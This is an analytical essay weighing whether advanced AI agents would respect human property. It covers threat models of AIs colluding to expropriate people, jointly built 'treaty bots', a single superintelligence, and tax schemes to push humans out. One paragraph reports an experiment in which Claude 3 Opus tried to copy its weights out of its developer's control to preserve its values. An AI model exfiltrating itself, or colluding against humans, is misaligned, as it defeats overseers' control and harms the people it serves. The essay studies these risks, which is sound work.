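Delay, by contrast, raises the added risk needed for the AI to spare human property. Suppose the AI expects to be in danger only in 30 years, and its yearly discount factor is 0.95. A loss that far off counts for only about a fifth as much as a loss now. If its holdings don't grow in the meantime, the added risk must be about 4.7% instead of 1%.

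The required risk is small in most of these cases, which favours Assadi. But q includes only the risk that the seizure itself creates. If an AI's holdings would be just as safe after people had lost theirs, q is zero, and fear for its own property gives the AI no reason to spare theirs.

### Whether an AI would expect to be next

Filan suggests that AI agents could rob everyone who produced nothing and spare everyone who produced something. A productive AI would then have no reason to worry about being robbed itself.

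Assadi replies in the interview that AI systems become obsolete too. He imagines three kinds, from the weakest, A, to the strongest, C. A is useful today, but better systems will eventually do its work more cheaply, and it will then be living on its savings, just as people are. If A helps establish that useless owners can be robbed, the same rule will apply to A once it is obsolete. He adds, more tentatively, that some AI systems might want to retire.

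This depends on AI progress continuing after people have become obsolete. Filan finds that plausible, though he can imagine progress reaching a limit. Assadi thinks that even then, changing tastes or business methods could put an AI out of work. An AI might keep itself useful through upgrades, but Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan expects upgrading people to be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade.

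The fear must also be held by agents whose help is needed to rob people. If A holds only 20% of the power, B and C can rob people without it, and A's worries about old age won't stop them. A is then like the third farmer in the Icelandic model of coordinated punishment, whom the other two did not need.

Assadi has a separate argument for why the strongest systems, which may never expect anyone to rob them, would spare human property. If they robbed people, weaker AI systems might stop working for them or demand higher pay. Suppose people's property is worth 20 to the strongest systems, which pay weaker ones 40 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent yearly cost is worth 20 times its annual amount, so a lasting pay rise of 2.5%, or 1 a year, would cancel the whole gain.

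Filan answers that the strongest systems could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A human who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of himself, so conquest might tempt AI systems more than it tempts people. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, and that weaker systems facing robbery could destroy their own data centres. The strongest systems might also still need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive work, and would have to build more if they destroyed the existing ones.

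Weaker systems might not be able to carry out that threat. Filan points out that as computers become more valuable, their owners will have more reason to protect them. The weaker systems would also have no reason to strike unless they saw the robbery of people as a danger to themselves.

Human treatment of animals is an awkward case for Assadi's argument. Filan says that people now have some reason to worry about how more capable AI systems will treat them, yet they still kill pigs. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about setting an example for AI systems, whereas AI systems will always have known that better ones are coming. He adds that animals don't follow the norm themselves, since they kill one another and sometimes people. But Filan thinks that even among the people he knows who work on AI risk, only a minority are vegetarian, so knowing about a possible precedent has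 evidently not been enough to change most of their diets.

### A line between people and AI agents

Assadi's point about obsolescence answers an objection based on usefulness. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that protects every AI and no human, because that rule would still protect an AI that became obsolete.

The strongest case for expecting AIs to respect each other's property but not people's is in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that an AI that took people's property need not alarm other AIs, just as seeing a man take eggs from a hen in his barn would not make you think he was a thief who might rob you. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without pretending that people own most of the Earth.

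The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board. Few people would expect this arrangement to last, even though nobody could say when or how the human residents would end it. The example is a good reason to doubt that much stronger agents would keep obeying weaker ones. It is a weaker reason to doubt that humans would keep some property, because the residents would gain far more by taking over a city than AI agents would by taking the last 1% of the world's wealth.

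A clear line between people and AIs weakens the argument by lowering q in the calculation above. Suppose an AI thinks its risk of being robbed will rise by 20 percentage points if other agents treat the seizure as a precedent for robbing the weak, and not at all if they treat it as a special case. If people own 1% of wealth, the AI is deterred when it sees more than about a 5% chance that others will treat the seizure as a precedent. If the line is so obvious that this chance is only 2%, q is 0.4%, and the AI expects to gain from the seizure.

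The line between humans and AIs also makes a seizure easier to organise. An AI that wanted to rob an arbitrary group would have to sound out allies, any of which might expose it. But if every AI already expected the others to side against humans, with that line as the focal point for where the law stops, none would have to risk making the first approach.

Assadi doubts the line between humans and AIs would stand out. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and very few lead to extermination. He thinks mixed coalitions of people and AIs are at least as likely, and so are rival coalitions of AIs once people matter less. An AI whose company has human shareholders and whose main competitor is another AI has no obvious reason to join that competitor against its own shareholders. Having many kinds of AI with different abilities would also make it harder to agree where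 to draw the line.

Assadi compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon has legal structures and software that the man may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. Understanding simple trade is enough to get him simple property rights. Assadi follows the researcher Katja Grace in arguing that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if people could explain the job and what the ants would get in return.

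The ice-cream seller is a weak example of self-enforcing property, however, because the police and courts protect him. Alaska is a better example, since the other states could change the law and use the government's forces against it.

Giving AIs rights could help to blur the line between them and humans. Assadi argues that if people deny rights to every AI, they give all AIs a common grievance and a common enemy. In the Third Servile War, a slave revolt against Rome, the rebels crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. *Against Coercion* similarly argues that independent AI agents will not willingly preserve norms that people have used to suppress them, even if they might otherwise have come to share those norms.

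Assadi would give rights not to current systems but to future ones with consistent goals that last from one task to the next. These AIs could earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build AIs that chose to repay the expense of training them. Filan objects that a company able to build such AIs could probably make them safe without giving them rights. Assadi expects early systems to be fairly easy to align, but thinks the values of later generations will drift. Property rights would then serve as a second safeguard.

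The deterrent also requires agents to care about their own future. *Against Coercion* cites an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as evidence that some already do. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights out of Anthropic's control 35–80% of the time when it had the opportunity, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned wanting to keep its values. This suggests some concern for the future, but an agent may try to protect its values without caring whether anyone robs it in 30 years.

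### Agents that could inspect one another's minds

Even without a clear line between human and AI property, AI agents might not need to see how others treated human property to judge whether their own was safe. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It suggests that they might read one another's minds directly. An AI could then check whether another would rob it, instead of guessing from how the other had treated people. If current designs made this too difficult, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check.

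They could also build a third AI together that both would trust to represent their interests. Assadi uses the term "treaty bot" for an AI that the parties to an agreement jointly design to enforce it. Unlike a smart contract, it could interpret the agreement and might be able to use physical force. The parties would examine it while they built it, and each could accept its rulings because none of them controlled it.

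If a treaty bot made every party's property secure, the parties could seize human property without putting their own at risk. Partial protection would also weaken the deterrent. If the bot could prevent nine in ten later robberies of the parties, it would cut an underlying risk of 1% to 0.1%. If people held 1% of wealth, the underlying risk would then have to exceed 10% before fear of robbery deterred a seizure.

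Assadi doubts, for several reasons, that such methods would remove the problem. He first argues that exchanging neural networks would not remove the two obstacles to bargaining described earlier, hidden strength and the inability to make binding promises, because the networks are too opaque. One party might hide a flaw in a treaty bot while helping to build it. A less sophisticated party might be unable to find the flaw, or to contribute to the design at all.

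These are good reasons to expect imperfect treaties, but imperfect treaties may be enough to lower q below the level that keeps people safe. They also don't help people join. According to the supplement, people could not propose a trustworthy design themselves or recognise when another party's design would cheat them.

Weaker AIs might be in the same position as humans, however. If only the most capable systems could check a treaty bot, the line would run between those systems and everyone else. An AI that expected to be on the wrong side of that line would share people's interest in keeping the older property rules. Assadi's second rival to the existing system draws this line, giving property rights only to agents with superhuman powers of coordination. Another rival draws it between humans and AIs.

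The remaining alternative to his scenario is a single superintelligent owner. He accepts that property rights would not restrain it, because it would have nobody to set a bad example for. According to the supplement, such an AI might well emerge, either by outpacing its competitors or through a merger of several AIs. The AIs might fuse their minds or build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Bostrom would call the result a singleton, and the successor would need no property rules to settle disputes between its makers.

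In the interview, Assadi says he doesn't see the use of merging. Researchers can average two models of the same size, but as far as he knows nobody uses this in practice. He thinks it would be much more useful to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. But in the supplement's account, the reason to fuse minds is to avoid wasteful competition, and today's averaging methods are weak evidence about whether future AIs could do that.

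Assadi also thinks that one AI is unlikely to pull far ahead quickly. In the model he uses, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up on its own if r is above 1 and otherwise fizzles out. Based on recent data, there is perhaps an even chance that r is above 1. But computing power and data were also growing in those years, whereas the supply of computing power would be roughly fixed during a rapid software explosion. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%, though he calls the estimates of r extremely noisy.

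This possibility accounts for much of the danger he thinks would remain. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough guesses he made in conversation, but they fit his view that property rights would reduce the danger without guaranteeing safety.

### What conquerors left alone

Assadi also argues that total expropriation has been rarer in history than people think. Under British rule in India, some royal houses kept their lands, and Hyderabad's royal house lost its lands only in 1948, after the British had left. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He says that the Mongols who conquered China first meant to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let people keep working and tax them.

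These conquests show that a strong group need not take everything, but the conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Yelü Chucai argued that living farmers were worth more than grass, and Assadi says that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. This fits the argument from trade better than the argument from precedent, which is supposed to protect people who are of no use. The survival of a few royal estates is also weak evidence of what happened to ordinary owners.

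Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to dismiss. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, though how much is disputed. Europeans arrived around 1800. By Assadi's account, the Tasmanians had no government that the Europeans could negotiate with. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they died out. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women whom seal hunters took as wives.

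Assadi accepts that this seizure may have been rational for the settlers. He attributes it to the enormous capability gap and to the two peoples never having shared a system of property. He hopes that AI systems will be different because they will enter the human economy gradually. An AI can already be better than nearly everyone at competitive programming and still be worse than a junior developer at much of the job, so people and AIs will need each other for some time. By the time the gap is as large as it was in Tasmania, both would have been using the same property system for a long time.

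A common legal system would help, but treaties and a court ruling did not save the Cherokees' land. Their removal did not obviously make settlers' own property less safe, and Assadi offers no evidence that the seizure of Tasmania did either. Assadi himself says that conquerors have tended to take more when the gap in sophistication was larger. If the gap between AI agents and people kept widening, people would depend more and more on the shared legal system to offset that tendency.

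### The first AI to steal

An AI might also steal alone rather than with the others. Suppose there are 200 equal AIs and people own 1% of all wealth. A single AI that took everything people owned would gain about twice its own wealth, so fear of losing its original holdings would not deter it. It would hold back only if the other AIs were likely to punish it.

Filan worries that one such theft could set off others. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that once one does, the rest have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 200 AIs will expropriate somebody.

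Assadi agrees that a chain reaction is possible. He suggests that AIs might police one another because a theft by any of them would undermine the whole system. The other 199 would certainly be strong enough to punish a thief. But punishing a strong thief takes a lot of resources, and each AI would gain from the punishment only if the theft made its own property less safe. If they all regarded people as a special case, they would have little reason to intervene, except perhaps to stop the thief from growing too powerful.

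Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property in them. People could also lose a great deal without anyone openly breaking the rules. Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan to press Native nations into selling most of their land was economically rational, though he does not say it was just. AI agents might make people similar offers.

They might also use taxes. Suppose a person lives on a plot that brings him 30 a year, and machines on the same plot would earn 50. A tax of 40 on every plot would leave an AI owner with 10 and force the person to sell. The tax would apply to everyone without naming its victims, and laws whose victims were not yet named did much better in Rehm's voting experiment. An AI whose machines would one day be out of date would have a reason to vote against the tax, but only if it noticed in time that it would eventually be unable to pay.
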